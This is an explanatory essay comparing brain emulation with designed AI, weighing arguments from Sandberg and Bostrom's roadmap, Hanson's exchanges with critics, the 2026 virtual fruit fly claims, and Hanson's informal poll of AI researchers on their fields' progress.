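# Is Copying a Brain an Engineering Problem and Building AI a Problem of Insight?

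## Two routes to machine intelligence and two kinds of difficulty

Brain emulation is a proposed way to make an intelligent machine by copying an existing brain into software. Researchers would map the structure of one particular brain in fine detail, then use the map to build a computer model that behaves as that brain would have. The more familiar route is designed AI, which people build without copying a particular brain, either by writing its rules by hand or by training it on data. Chess programs and chatbots are examples of designed AI.

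Supporters of brain emulation have long faced the objection that designed AI will reach human ability first, leaving little reason to copy brains. They usually reply that the two projects are hard in different ways. They say that copying a brain would need only better versions of known tools, while building AI from scratch needs new ideas, and nobody can predict when those will come. Whether they are right depends on what counts as a copy, and on how a very large job differs from one that nobody yet knows how to do.

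### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator is a program that reproduces the inner workings of another machine. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a March 2026 essay in the newsletter Preserving Hope, gives the example of a laptop running a Nintendo 64 game. The emulator reproduces the logic of the console's processor, memory and graphics hardware, so the game behaves as it did on the original. A weather model, by contrast, uses approximations that are coarser than the real processes in the atmosphere. It forecasts next week's temperature fairly well, but its forecasts fail further out.

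Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap from Oxford University, applied this distinction to brains. A simulation matches some of a brain's outputs without necessarily reproducing the causes behind them. An emulation reproduces the causes too, at a chosen level of detail, closely enough to behave as that brain would. They also put the difference mathematically. Let x(t) be the brain's state at time t, I its input and O its outward behaviour. Then

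x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)),

where f is the rule that carries one state into the next and g is the rule that turns a state into behaviour. A model simulates the brain if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if its own rule for moving from state to state is f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

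Taken strictly, this standard is too demanding, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically. A tiny error in the starting state then grows until the model and the original no longer match. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a looser standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. The copy would then behave in a way the original might have.

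*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses a more everyday example, a large language model (a program that learns the statistical patterns of text) trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent a plausible answer, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the brain that wrote it. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the actual memory or report that there was none. The diary model is a simulation, and also a piece of designed AI. Nobody could tell it from an emulation by its answers as long as the questions stayed close to what the diary covers.

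Lifelike behaviour is therefore weak evidence of emulation. In March 2026, for example, Andregg (2026), chief executive of the start-up Eon Systems, announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* that the company had joined a map of a fly's brain to a simulated body, using a very simple model of each neuron, and claimed "91% behavior accuracy". The virtual fly walked, groomed itself and fed. But the Preserving Hope essay pointed out that the brain model only chose among commands such as "go forward". Separate software, trained in advance, moved the legs, and a short script of hand-written rules could have produced much the same video.

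In December 2025, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington began what amounts to a control experiment, and they posted a preprint on it in response to Eon's announcement, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. They connected a simulation of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and used reinforcement learning, a form of automated trial and error, to train the combination to walk. It learned to do so, which means that a walking virtual fly does not prove that a fly's brain is controlling it. Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, conceded to The Transmitter that the company's model was "not a full blown copy of a fly", and Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) calls the work a first step.

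Comparing the model's internal activity with that of a living fly's brain would settle the matter. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes emulation research, proposes in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that the model's neurons should fire in the same patterns, sequences and rhythms as the living fly's. Zanichelli and colleagues set a separate entry requirement, which they call a minimal brain emulation. It includes an accurate map of connections, a diversity of cell types, and connections that grow and disappear as they do in life. A model that meets this requirement is only a candidate, and its faithfulness must still be measured. Nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful copy needs, although Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the finest details will not matter.

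### From a preserved brain to a running program

A neuron is a cell that adds up incoming signals and, when the total passes a threshold, sends a brief electrical pulse, or spike, along a fibre. A synapse is a junction where a spike in one neuron makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. An adult fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses.

Emulation would involve scanning a preserved brain, turning the images into a model, and running the model. Scanning destroys the brain because technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick, and photograph every section, usually with an electron microscope.

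Software then traces the outline of each neuron through the stack of images, a step called segmentation. People find and correct the software's mistakes in a step called proofreading. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) reports that proofreading the first version of one complete fly brain map took 33 person-years. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons in a nervous system connect to which others. Researchers can write it as a table in which the entry A_ij counts the synapses from neuron j to neuron i, with a plus or minus sign where they know whether the connection excites or inhibits.

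A connectome does not contain everything needed to model a brain. Mineault explains that it gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it, or the electrical properties of the cells. Some of these values come from neural recording, which measures the activity of neurons in a living animal using electrodes or molecules that glow when a cell is active. Modellers use recordings both to fill in what the wiring leaves open and to check whether the finished model behaves correctly. Ideally, the recordings and the map would come from the same animal, recorded alive and scanned after death, but Zanichelli and colleagues describe such paired datasets as exceptionally rare.

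Running the model means computing the state of every neuron from moment to moment, preferably with a simulated or robotic body attached, so that the model's output affects its next sensory input. Hobbyists tried this in September 2026, after the release of a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, which *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presents. They soon had virtual flies playing video games. Mineault looked at the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement through the wiring. One demonstration's creator admitted that his fly had learned a single music track and could not play any other.

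### Designed AI

Designed AI starts from the task, not from a brain to copy. Its founding document is the proposal for a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines this proposal at length. The organisers conjectured that every feature of intelligence could be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". They thought ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as using language and forming concepts.

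In much early work, programmers took that conjecture literally and tried to write the descriptions down. Developers now mostly rely on training instead. They choose a general structure and a measure of success, and a computer adjusts a very large set of numbers until the system scores well. Many of these systems are artificial neural networks, whose units are loosely modeled on real neurons. They still count as designed AI because their connection strengths come from training rather than from anyone's brain.

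### Grind and insight

The emulation supporters' reply depends on a distinction that Armstrong and Sotala (2012) state plainly in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. They note that some forecasters expect AI to come from "grind", or "lots of hard work and money", while others expect it to need "insight", meaning new and unexpected ideas. The 2014 paper with ÓhÉigeartaigh defines grind more precisely as effort and resources spent with confidence that they will reach the goal, and adds that the difference between grind and insight is one of degree.

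"Engineering problem" and "insight problem" are more descriptive names for much the same pair. People can solve an engineering problem by improving and scaling up techniques that already work on a small scale. An insight problem needs an idea that nobody has had yet, so effort alone doesn't determine when it will be solved. Either kind of problem can be large or small. An engineering problem may take a century and cost more than anyone will pay, and Sandberg and Bostrom call emulation "a formidable engineering and research problem".

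Armstrong and Sotala think people forecast grind quite well. Project managers estimate decently how long projects will take, provided they are not directly involved, and the announced release dates of video games, though often too optimistic, are seldom absurd. Their strongest example is Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in computing power produced by many engineers at many firms. These examples are more illustrations than a systematic test, and none involves anything as unfamiliar as copying a brain.

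Armstrong and Sotala use mathematics to illustrate how hard it is to predict an insight. They ask how anyone could have estimated the time needed to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years when they wrote. They ask the same about P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Mathematicians seldom date such results in advance, and Armstrong and Sotala argue that AI may be even harder to forecast. The Riemann hypothesis had an exact statement and lacked only a proof, whereas nobody can say what ideas about intelligence are missing, or whether any are. Forecasting would be somewhat easier if several different ideas could each lead to AI separately, but Armstrong and Sotala want good grounds before assuming that.

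The record of AI forecasts is roughly what we would expect if this were true. Armstrong and colleagues examined 95 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, of when human-level AI would arrive. The standard deviation was 26 years for experts' predictions and 27 for non-experts', excluding dates beyond 2100. But this spread does not prove that AI needs insight. The explanation they stress is that AI forecasters get almost no feedback on whether they are right, and forecasters of a distant engineering project would get just as little.

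Assuming grind also doesn't make a forecast trustworthy. Armstrong and Sotala criticize predictions such as "computers will match the brain's speed in such a year, so AI will arrive then" for not showing that speed is all that is missing. They make an exception for brain emulation, where they find the case for grind convincing. Their endorsement is some evidence for that case, but weaker than it might be, because the 2012 paper leaves the supporting analysis to later work, and Armstrong belonged to the same Oxford institute as Sandberg and Bostrom and had commented on their roadmap.

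Experts can also misclassify a problem. The Dartmouth organisers estimated how many people and months their work would need, but it turned out to be vastly harder than they supposed. Armstrong and colleagues judge that this estimate would have seemed the most reliable one available at the time. A problem's class can also change, because once somebody has the missing idea, the remaining work may be ordinary engineering. Any classification should therefore include the date it was made.

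### The reply as two claims

Sandberg and Bostrom give an early version of this reply in their introduction. They write that emulation has a well-defined goal and seems achievable "by extrapolations of current technology", whereas with artificial intelligence "we do not have any clear metric of how far we are from success". Many supporters of the reply make a stronger claim, that AI is still missing an idea. This doesn't follow from the lack of a metric, since a project can have the ideas it needs and still have no way to measure its progress.

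In its full form the reply consists of two claims:

- **The emulation claim:** copying a brain needs no new insight.
- **The designed-AI claim:** building human-level AI without copying a brain does need new insight.

Each claim can be true or false without the other. If attempts to copy a brain all fail because we are missing some principle of how brains learn, the emulation claim is false, but designed AI may still need new ideas of its own. If designed AI needs only bigger computers and more training, the designed-AI claim is false, but copying a brain may still be plain engineering. If so, both projects would be engineering problems, and supporters of emulation would have to argue about cost and speed instead. Evidence about one claim may therefore not bear on the other. A complete map of a mouse's brain would support the emulation claim but would not show whether designed AI needs insight,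 and a brilliant chatbot would not show that brains are hard to copy. Even if both claims are true, emulation may not arrive first, because the insight that designed AI needs could come early.

The view that brain emulation is an engineering problem still has supporters. The Preserving Hope essay quotes Eon's stated mission as "solving brain emulation as an engineering sprint, not a decades-long research program", but argues that years of tedious measurement and model-fitting lie ahead even for a fly. This disputes Eon's timeline more than its view of emulation as engineering, since tedious measurement takes labor rather than new ideas. Zanichelli and colleagues raise a harder problem for that view. They list inferring a neural circuit's function from its structure as an unsolved challenge, which more data might solve, but which might instead require an idea that nobody has had.

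As of December 2026, designed AI does much skilled work, including programming and research mathematics. Nobody has yet faithfully emulated any animal's brain.

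## The case that a brain can be copied without a theory of intelligence

Proponents of brain emulation claim that copying a brain needs no new insight. They accept that brains are complex and that neuroscientists aren't close to explaining thought, but they think someone could copy a brain without being able to explain it, much as a typist can copy a page in a language she doesn't speak. The typist still has to know the alphabet, and much of the argument over emulation is about what the brain's equivalent of the alphabet is and whether neuroscientists know it yet.

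### Porting a program without understanding it

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) gives an early version of the argument. Robin Hanson, later an economist at George Mason University, had spent nine years in AI research and suspected that designing intelligence from scratch might be among the hardest design tasks people ever face. He noted that many AI researchers disagreed. If he was right, computers as powerful as a brain would exist well before anyone knew how to program them to think, and people could use them to run copies of brains instead.

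He compared this to porting software, which means moving an existing program to a new machine or language instead of writing a new program. A programmer who knows the language can port a program line by line without understanding how the whole program works. In a brain, the language would be the behaviour of small parts such as cells, and the program would be what billions of those parts do together.

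A brain can be copied without a theory of intelligence only if it divides into small units, which might be synapses, cells or clusters of cells. Each unit must have a limited set of internal states and a limited number of ways to affect other units. Researchers must also have a "good enough" model of how a unit's state changes in response to its inputs. The brain also has to be stable against small disturbances, so that slight errors in the unit models do not grow into different behaviour. Researchers could then take a brain apart, record every unit, its state and its connections, and run all the unit models together. Hanson expected the result to respond to the world as the original would have, even if it got some details wrong.

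Hanson thinks such unit models exist because physical influences are local and a small piece of tissue has only finitely many states that matter, so what a cell does next should depend on its own condition and on what reaches it. This would fail only if something exotic were happening in the brain. The physicist Roger Penrose has proposed that quantum gravity plays a part in thought, but Hanson considers this extremely unlikely. Sandberg and Bostrom also think quantum effects are unlikely to be an obstacle, citing estimates that delicate quantum states in the brain would break down about ten orders of magnitude faster than neurons operate.

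Some medical evidence also points to stability. Sandberg and Bostrom cite people who nearly drowned in cold water and recovered as the same people, even though their brain activity had stopped for a time. This suggests that memories and character are stored in the brain's physical structure, which a scan might capture, and not only in its ongoing activity, which a scan of dead tissue would lose. They think a copy would probably forget only the period just before the scan.

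But the argument from physics shows only that a model exists, and Hanson says it "may be hard to find". The argument would also hold if the smallest usable units were molecules, so it gives no reason to expect units of a convenient size. Hanson also allows that stability has limits, since early copies that got important details wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion, would probably go mad.

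The 1994 essay supposes that neuroscientists have already produced good models of the brain's small parts, and works out what would follow. It does not argue that producing those models is an engineering problem, so its claim is more modest than the one people now draw from it.

### Whether a brain has a specification

The technology writer Timothy B. Lee attacked the software comparison in *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain* in January 2011. He first objected that Hanson was describing emulation rather than "porting", since programmers have to understand a program in some detail to port it. His more serious objection was that emulation works only because people design computers. The designers write a specification that lists which details of the machine matter, so whoever builds the emulator can ignore everything else about the chips. Nobody wrote a specification for the brain,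 so modellers would have to guess which details to leave out, and Lee expected their small errors to grow, as errors do in long-range weather forecasts.

Hanson replied in *Signal Mappers Decouple*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that natural selection had done some of the designers' work. He described the brain as a signal processor, a system that maintains a particular relation between its inputs and its outputs. A signal processor can vary physically in far more ways than its signals do. It can warm up, be jolted or absorb stray chemicals, and it would stop working if these changes altered its signals too much. A working signal processor must therefore keep its signals largely independent of its other physical details, which Hanson called decoupling. The weather was not selected to process signals, so there is no reason to expect decoupling there. To model a brain, researchers would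 need to find only the quantities that carry signals and the rule by which each part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones.

He pointed out that people still function after a blow to the head, and that they can do most of their jobs after moderate doses of drugs that interfere with neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons. He added that about 200,000 people had artificial ears that did not reproduce the physics of a natural ear in detail. Besides, Hanson needed only copies that could replace human workers, and a copy that performed like a person on mild drugs would do. This is a much lower standard than emulating a particular person, because a copy could do its job well despite having lost many of the original's memories.

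The drug evidence supports Hanson only up to a point. It suggests that brains tolerate a good deal of interference, but drugs also change how people feel and act, so a model has to represent brain chemistry too. Single neurons can also matter. In an experiment that Sandberg and Bostrom cite, stimulating one neuron could influence an animal's decision about what it sensed. Hanson could reply that a spike in a neuron is a signal, and that his argument never implied that small signals are unimportant. But then a modeller who relies on decoupling knows that she must copy the signals and still has to find out which things are signals.

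Lee (2011) made much the same complaint in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*. If researchers have to identify the brain's key signals and work out how each part transforms them, they have to understand the brain in some detail after all. He also thought the artificial ear was a poor example. Engineers had known how to turn sound into electrical signals for more than a century, and they used that knowledge to build a device that did the ear's job in a different way, rather than scanning an ear and copying it. Lee seems right about this. An artificial ear is a simulation, and engineers could build it because they already understood what ears do.

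Lee's other example, protein folding, has held up less well. He argued that knowing all of a system's parts and rules may not be enough to predict what it does. Proteins are chains of molecules that fold into complicated shapes inside cells, and Lee doubted that even the most powerful computers would be able to predict the shape of an arbitrary protein within his readers' lifetimes, because the general problem belongs to a class that computer scientists call NP-hard. A reader pointed out that the label describes the hardest cases, not typical ones, and Lee accepted the caveat. In 2020 AlphaFold, an AI system from DeepMind, began predicting many protein shapes about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them. It learned from known structures and didn't simulate how a protein folds, so it is a success for designed AI and doesn't show that copying nature part by part is easy. Running a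 brain model is also a different kind of task. The computer updates each part and repeats, without searching for a best answer, so the work grows in proportion to the number of parts and steps.

Hanson answered that his approach required much less understanding than Lee supposed. Modellers would need a decent signal-processing model of each type of brain cell, and according to his post they already had pretty good ones for some types. He made the same argument a few years later in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, when the science journalist John Horgan asked how engineers could emulate something that scientists can't explain. Hanson said that explanation is a matter of degree, and that engineers need to know how each cell type processes signals but not why the connected cells produce a mind. He said emulation would require cheap computers, brain scans with enough spatial and chemical resolution,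 and models of every kind of brain cell. He thought none of these was good enough yet, but that all of them probably would be within roughly a century.

Both sides accept that copying a brain takes some understanding, and they disagree about how much. Modeling each type of cell is a much smaller task than developing a theory of intelligence, and physiologists can work on one type at a time. But they still have to discover how each type behaves, and they can't be sure in advance that a simple model will capture it.

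The economist Bryan Caplan thought Hanson's account of the mind had less content than it seemed to, and in Econlib (2012) he called the theories of minds as signal processors "eccentric tautologies". The decoupling argument risks being a tautology too. If a signal is defined as anything in a cell that affects behaviour, then copying all the signals must copy the behaviour, but we learn nothing about how many signals there are. Hanson admits in his post that nobody knows the number, and says only that it must be vastly smaller than the number of ways a brain can physically vary.

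### What the 2008 roadmap assumes

Sandberg and Bostrom make the case more systematically. They distinguish functional understanding (knowing why a piece of the brain is organised as it is) from detailed knowledge of how it is organised and how its parts respond. Either is possible without the other. For example, synchronised rhythms across groups of neurons may help the brain bind separate features into one concept. If they do, a correct model of the neurons and their connections will produce the rhythms even if the modellers don't know the theory. The modellers need a database of low-level facts about one brain, plus the local rules for how each part changes from moment to moment.

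The case for emulation depends heavily on not needing to understand how the brain produces intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom remark that if researchers reached a high-level understanding of the mind, they could probably use it to build AI. An emulation project that needed such a theory would lose most of its advantage, since anyone with the theory could try to build AI directly, without scanning a brain.

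They list their assumptions, partly so that experiments can test them. A computer must be able to calculate whatever brain activity affects behaviour. Understanding the brain's parts and their interactions must be enough to copy a brain, without a total understanding of it. They call this assumption non-organicism. There must be a level of detail below which finer details don't matter. Researchers must be able to understand the parts at that level well enough to model them accurately. A computer that people could build must be able to run the whole model. They also assume that researchers need to simulate only the brain and some parts of the body.

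The rest of the case depends on scale separation, the assumption that finer details stop mattering below some level. Sandberg and Bostrom explain it with examples from physics. In a laser, huge numbers of atoms interact with an oscillating electromagnetic field, but a physicist can accurately simulate how the beam's few large-scale patterns, called modes, grow and decay without following any of the atoms. Similarly, someone can reproduce the logic of a computer chip without tracking the currents inside it. In a turbulent fluid, however, small swirls keep affecting large ones, so a modeller can't safely ignore the finer details at any level of description.

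Nobody knows whether brains have a separation of scales, as lasers do, or lack one, as turbulence does. The roadmap suggests several levels where it might occur. A simple model of a synapse's effects might replace all the chemistry inside it, or modellers might be able to track the concentrations of molecules without following individual ones. A separation at the level of small columns of neurons would be very convenient, but Sandberg and Bostrom consider it less likely. They report that about 200 kinds of molecule take part in changing the strength of synapses, which could make synapses hard to simplify, but many may be redundant ways of carrying out a few basic functions.

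Hanson's decoupling argument is an argument for scale separation, and its reason for expecting some separation in brains does not apply to fluids. But there was no selection pressure to put the boundary where it would suit modellers. If a molecular quirk improved an animal's behaviour, natural selection could have favoured it, and the quirk would then be part of the signal. The physicist Richard Jones has argued that an emulation would have to model molecules and is therefore infeasible. Hanson's answer, in Overcoming Bias' *Reply to Jones on Ems*, repeats the decoupling passage from his exchange with Lee. That passage gives a general reason to doubt Jones, but no measurement that would settle where the boundary lies.

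Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that brain emulation is infeasible if brains have no suitable cut-off. They describe a way to look for one. Researchers could model a small, well-studied circuit at several levels of detail and compare each model with the living tissue, to see how much they can leave out before a model stops behaving like the tissue.

### Eleven levels of detail

The roadmap grew out of a May 2007 workshop in Oxford, where the neuroscientist John Fiala proposed a scale of possible levels of emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom's adapted version has eleven levels. The table gives their rough estimates of how many arithmetic operations per second it would take to run a human brain in real time at each level.

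| Level | What the model represents | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information processing in general terms, as in early AI | No estimate |
| 2 | Brain regions and the links between them | No estimate |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | Individual neurons that spike, with changing synapses | 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels within each neuron | 10²² |
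| 6 | Also the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ |
| 7 | Also proteins and gene activity | 10²⁶ |
| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| 9 | Also where those complexes are in the cell | 10³⁰ |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 10⁴³ |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | No estimate |

The level 5 figure shows how these estimates work. Modellers at this level divide each neuron into small compartments and treat the voltage within each one as uniform. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the whole brain has 10¹⁵ compartments and that each is updated 10,000 times per second, with about 1,000 operations per update, which gives 10²² operations per second. They describe all these figures as order-of-magnitude estimates and quite debatable.

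A modeller working further down the table generally needs less understanding and more computing power. At level 2, she would have to write down what each brain region does with its inputs, which is close to the theory of intelligence that emulation is supposed to avoid. At level 10, she would need to understand little beyond the mechanics of molecules, which physicists understand well, but no foreseeable computer could run the model. At the levels in between, if she can't work out why a cell behaves as it does, she can model the cell's parts and let its behaviour emerge from them.

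This trade-off seems to me the best argument that emulation is an engineering problem. A researcher who lacks an idea may have no way to make up for it when designing an AI, but when emulating a brain she can sometimes include more detail instead. Engineers know how to estimate and reduce the resources that the extra detail requires.

More detailed models need far more computing power, however. Moving from level 4 to level 5 multiplies the requirement by 10,000, and moving to level 6 multiplies it by another 1,000. The fastest supercomputers passed the estimate for level 4, 10¹⁸ operations per second, in 2022. Each step down also requires more measurements. A model of ion channels, for example, is useless unless the modeller knows which channels each cell has, and electron microscopes show the shapes of cells very well but reveal little about their chemistry. The modeller also still has to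 understand the parts at the lower level. Sandberg and Bostrom note that the biophysics of cell membranes, which she would need at level 5, is itself complex.

In an informal poll of the workshop on which level would be enough, the consensus was somewhere from level 4 to level 6. Two participants were more optimistic about models at higher levels. Two others thought that the first emulations might need some elements from levels 8 or 9. Once researchers had learned what to leave out, they thought, later emulations could run mostly at levels 4 and 5. Fiala thought that level 4 was the minimum needed to capture what is specific to an individual brain, but that a full emulation would probably need level 6 or lower.

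The participants also agreed that levels 4 to 6 would need scans with a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. The thinnest nerve fibres, and the narrow necks that join some synapses to their neurons, can be 50 nanometres across or less, so tracing them reliably requires images that resolve details several times smaller.

We should not give this consensus much weight. Sandberg and Bostrom thank thirteen workshop participants, including Hanson and several philosophers, and people who accept an invitation to plan brain emulation are likely to think it feasible. The poll is useful mainly because it shows that the proponents thought emulation would require more than the wiring diagram. Even level 4 includes the firing properties of neurons and the changing state of synapses, and much of the group expected to need more detail than that.

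### How much of "only engineering" survives

Later statements of the claim tend to be bolder than the roadmap. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom held that emulation needs no fundamental conceptual breakthrough, only an understanding of how the brain's basic computing elements work. In *Everything and More* (2022), the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum grants for the sake of argument that emulation "need not rely on any conceptual breakthrough". He adds in a footnote that this assumes neuroscience needs no such breakthrough to make sense of the connectome, which is a very large assumption. He then asks which of a brain's properties a copy must reproduce. He thinks the job is extremely difficult engineering but looks feasible if the wiring is enough, and he finds the route much less clear if the brain's chemistry matters too.

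Eon's "engineering sprint" is the 2026 version of the claim. Eon Systems lists both Hanson and Sandberg as advisers, which ties it directly to the older argument. Eon Systems' *Upload the Human*, which looks like a trial version of the company's homepage, reports that Eon's software predicts neural activity from anatomy with 70 percent accuracy, and calls the rest of the way "a data problem, not a science problem". But it also calls the gap between structure and function "the hardest open question in neuroscience", which is difficult to reconcile with planning the work as an engineering sprint.

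The roadmap does not support a claim this strong. Sandberg and Bostrom write that "brain emulation cannot be achieved without some functional understanding," though they expect the amount needed to be small. Researchers need theories to decide which data to collect, and they need to know something about how whole brains behave to test the result. Sandberg and Bostrom also call scale separation "a basic science question", to be answered by advances in computational neuroscience and by trial and error.

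Sandberg and Bostrom's plan has two phases. In the first, researchers develop the basic methods and find out whether emulation is feasible, how much detail it needs and which techniques work best. The second begins when they have an automated process that can scan a piece of brain tissue, interpret the images and produce a working model. Under the plan, the main task then becomes scaling up techniques that already work on a small scale. That is almost exactly what an engineering problem is, so by Sandberg and Bostrom's own account emulation becomes one only in the second phase.

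More funding could fairly easily buy more microscopes or computers if those were the bottleneck, but Sandberg and Bostrom expect gaps in neuroscientists' understanding to respond less to investment. They say the hardest and least understood issue is working out from images how each cell and synapse behaves. They give the example of "silent" synapses, which lack certain receptors and so do not pass on signals in the normal way until stimulation activates them. Under an electron microscope, these look the same as working synapses. A better electron microscope image might therefore not help, although a method that detects the receptors probably would.

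The record since 2008 is some evidence that the first phase is hard. Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle that year to attempting to emulate an invertebrate, but 18 years later nobody has faithfully emulated one. This counts against the view that the necessary techniques already existed, but it isn't strong evidence of a missing idea, because few people have tried and the effort has been small compared with that spent on designed AI.

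None of this makes emulation an insight problem either, because for most questions in the first phase, researchers know what to do next. They can record from each type of cell, fit models at several levels of detail, and see which ones fail. Sandberg and Bostrom think it very likely that an emulation will have to include undiscovered neurotransmitters and ion channels, but they expect these to resemble the known ones and cause only minor difficulty. This is ordinary research, somewhere between engineering and waiting for an idea. The main danger is that researchers may find that a faithful copy needs more detail than anyone can measure or simulate, in which case a brilliant idea might be the only way forward.

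Hanson and the roadmap give good reasons to think that nobody needs a theory of intelligence to copy a brain. But they do not show that copying one is only an engineering problem, because someone first has to find adequate models of the brain's parts.

Eon hopes to get those models by machine learning. According to Eon Systems' *Head of AI Research / Engineering* (2025), a job advertisement, the company collects large neuroscientific datasets to "train machine learning based brain emulations". If this works, researchers would not have to work out each cell type by hand, and much of the first phase might become a matter of collecting data and buying computers. Emulation would then have become an engineering problem by using machine learning, the main technique of designed AI.

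A model trained to match recorded activity may turn out to be only a simulation. Eon Systems concedes that its virtual fly does not prove that structure alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour, and says that a broad range of behaviour will probably require additional learning and more recordings.

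## The case that designed AI must wait for ideas, and Hanson's poll of researchers

If copying a brain takes only ordinary research, that gives emulation an advantage only if designed AI needs something more. Supporters of emulation say that designed AI still lacks necessary ideas, but they have defended this claim in two conflicting ways. Sandberg and Bostrom say that nobody can tell how far away success is, while Hanson says that it is far away and that experienced researchers can roughly estimate how far.

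### An unknown distance or a long one

If AI has no clear measure of progress, as Sandberg and Bostrom hold, then nobody can predict when it will arrive. A commenter on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias similarly wrote that even serious researchers had usually been wrong about general AI and that it was better to admit ignorance. But this version of the argument gives no reason to expect emulation to finish first, because AI could still arrive early.

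Hanson expects emulation to finish first, but he doesn't think AI depends on one great idea. In another post on Overcoming Bias, he says he expects people to accumulate a great many specific tools over a long time. He calls it "pretty crazy", though not impossible, to think that a single team will discover a few key insights and quickly build a system better than everything else at almost all mental work. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reprints some of his reasons. Hanson says that in sixty years of AI research, the high-level design of systems made only a modest difference to how well they worked, and that new designs were becoming rarer. He compares brains to cities and ecosystems, where the overall plan matters less than "a mass of capable detail".

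Hanson gave more general evidence in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI. He asks how "lumpy" innovation is, meaning how much of it comes in big jumps. Citations of academic papers are not very lumpy in any field, since the few most-cited papers receive a small share of the total. The performance of the best locomotive also rose fairly smoothly from about 1800 on. Hanson accepts that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat top human players at the board game Go, was a jump, but he thinks computing had seen jumps of that size before.

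Neither comparison is very close. Citations measure how often researchers refer to a paper, which may have little to do with how much it improved any machine. The locomotive record begins with working locomotives, so it leaves out the invention of the first one, and that is the kind of step people mean when they talk about inventing general AI.

Lumpiness matters because it changes the odds of an early arrival. Hanson's example is an AI that is two centuries away on average. If it depends on one insight that is equally likely to come in any year, its chance of arriving is 1 in 200 each year, about 10 percent within twenty years, and about 39 percent within a century. If it needs thousands of small innovations, the quick and slow ones mostly cancel out. Hanson suggests that the total wait might then vary by 10 percent either way, which would make arrival within a century almost impossible.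 He expects emulation in roughly a century, so designed AI with the same average wait has a good chance of arriving first if it depends on one insight and almost none if it depends on thousands of small innovations.

The two versions therefore conflict. If Sandberg and Bostrom are right that the distance can't be measured, we learn little from a researcher's estimate that her field has covered 5 percent of it. If Hanson is right, designed AI is hardly an insight problem. It needs new ideas, but no single one is crucial and they come at a steady rate, so people can forecast it much as they would a very long building project.

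They might be reconciled if experts have a rough sense of the distance even without a clear metric, but Hanson needs a more precise estimate. By his method, a field that has covered 5 percent of the distance in twenty years has almost four centuries to go, while one that has covered 20 percent has eighty years to go, which would make it about as far off as emulation.

### What Hanson asked and what people told him

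Hanson began polling researchers in August 2012 at UAI, a conference on reasoning under uncertainty in AI. He had left AI research in 1993, so he could compare the field with what he remembered. The demonstration that impressed him most was of a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Human judges rated 26.7 percent of its sentences as true and 7.9 percent as describing an important event in the video. Hanson thought this was good work on a very hard problem, but that there was still a long way to go.

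In *AI Progress Estimate*, a blog post that he kept extending until 2017, Hanson asked how much of the distance to human-level abilities AI had covered in the last twenty years, measured from where the field stood at the start of that period. His own guess was 5 to 10 percent, at least in the areas related to probability that he knew best, with no noticeable acceleration. He thought the field might have slowed over thirty years, because a 1988 book by the computer scientist Judea Pearl had been such a large advance. A few other people at UAI with twenty years' experience roughly agreed with him. He then asked experts in other subfields as he met them, and usually reported whether they had seen the pace change.

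In October 2013 he added the rule that people should judge a field as researchers had conceived of it twenty years earlier. Otherwise they could pick out the areas that had done well and call those the field. A specialist in a technique that had become popular because it worked would report fast progress, and nobody would be left to report on abandoned techniques.

This table lists all the answers, with the dates when Hanson added them to his post. A dash means that he reported nothing.

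| Added | Who | Where | Field | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2012 | A few long-standing researchers | UAI conference | Mainly probability in AI | 5–10% | None |
| Oct 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Singularity Summit | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None |
| Dec 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Artificial General Intelligence conference | Knowledge representation | 10% | None |
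| Oct 2013 | Wendy Hall | US National Science Foundation workshop | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | – |
| Oct 2013 | Claire Cardie | Same workshop | Natural language processing | 20% | – |
| Oct 2013 | Boi Faltings | Same workshop | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level 20 years earlier | – |
| May 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Private event | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
| Aug 2014 | Peter Norvig | After a talk by Hanson | Language and search | No figure; agreed with Cardie and Faltings | – |
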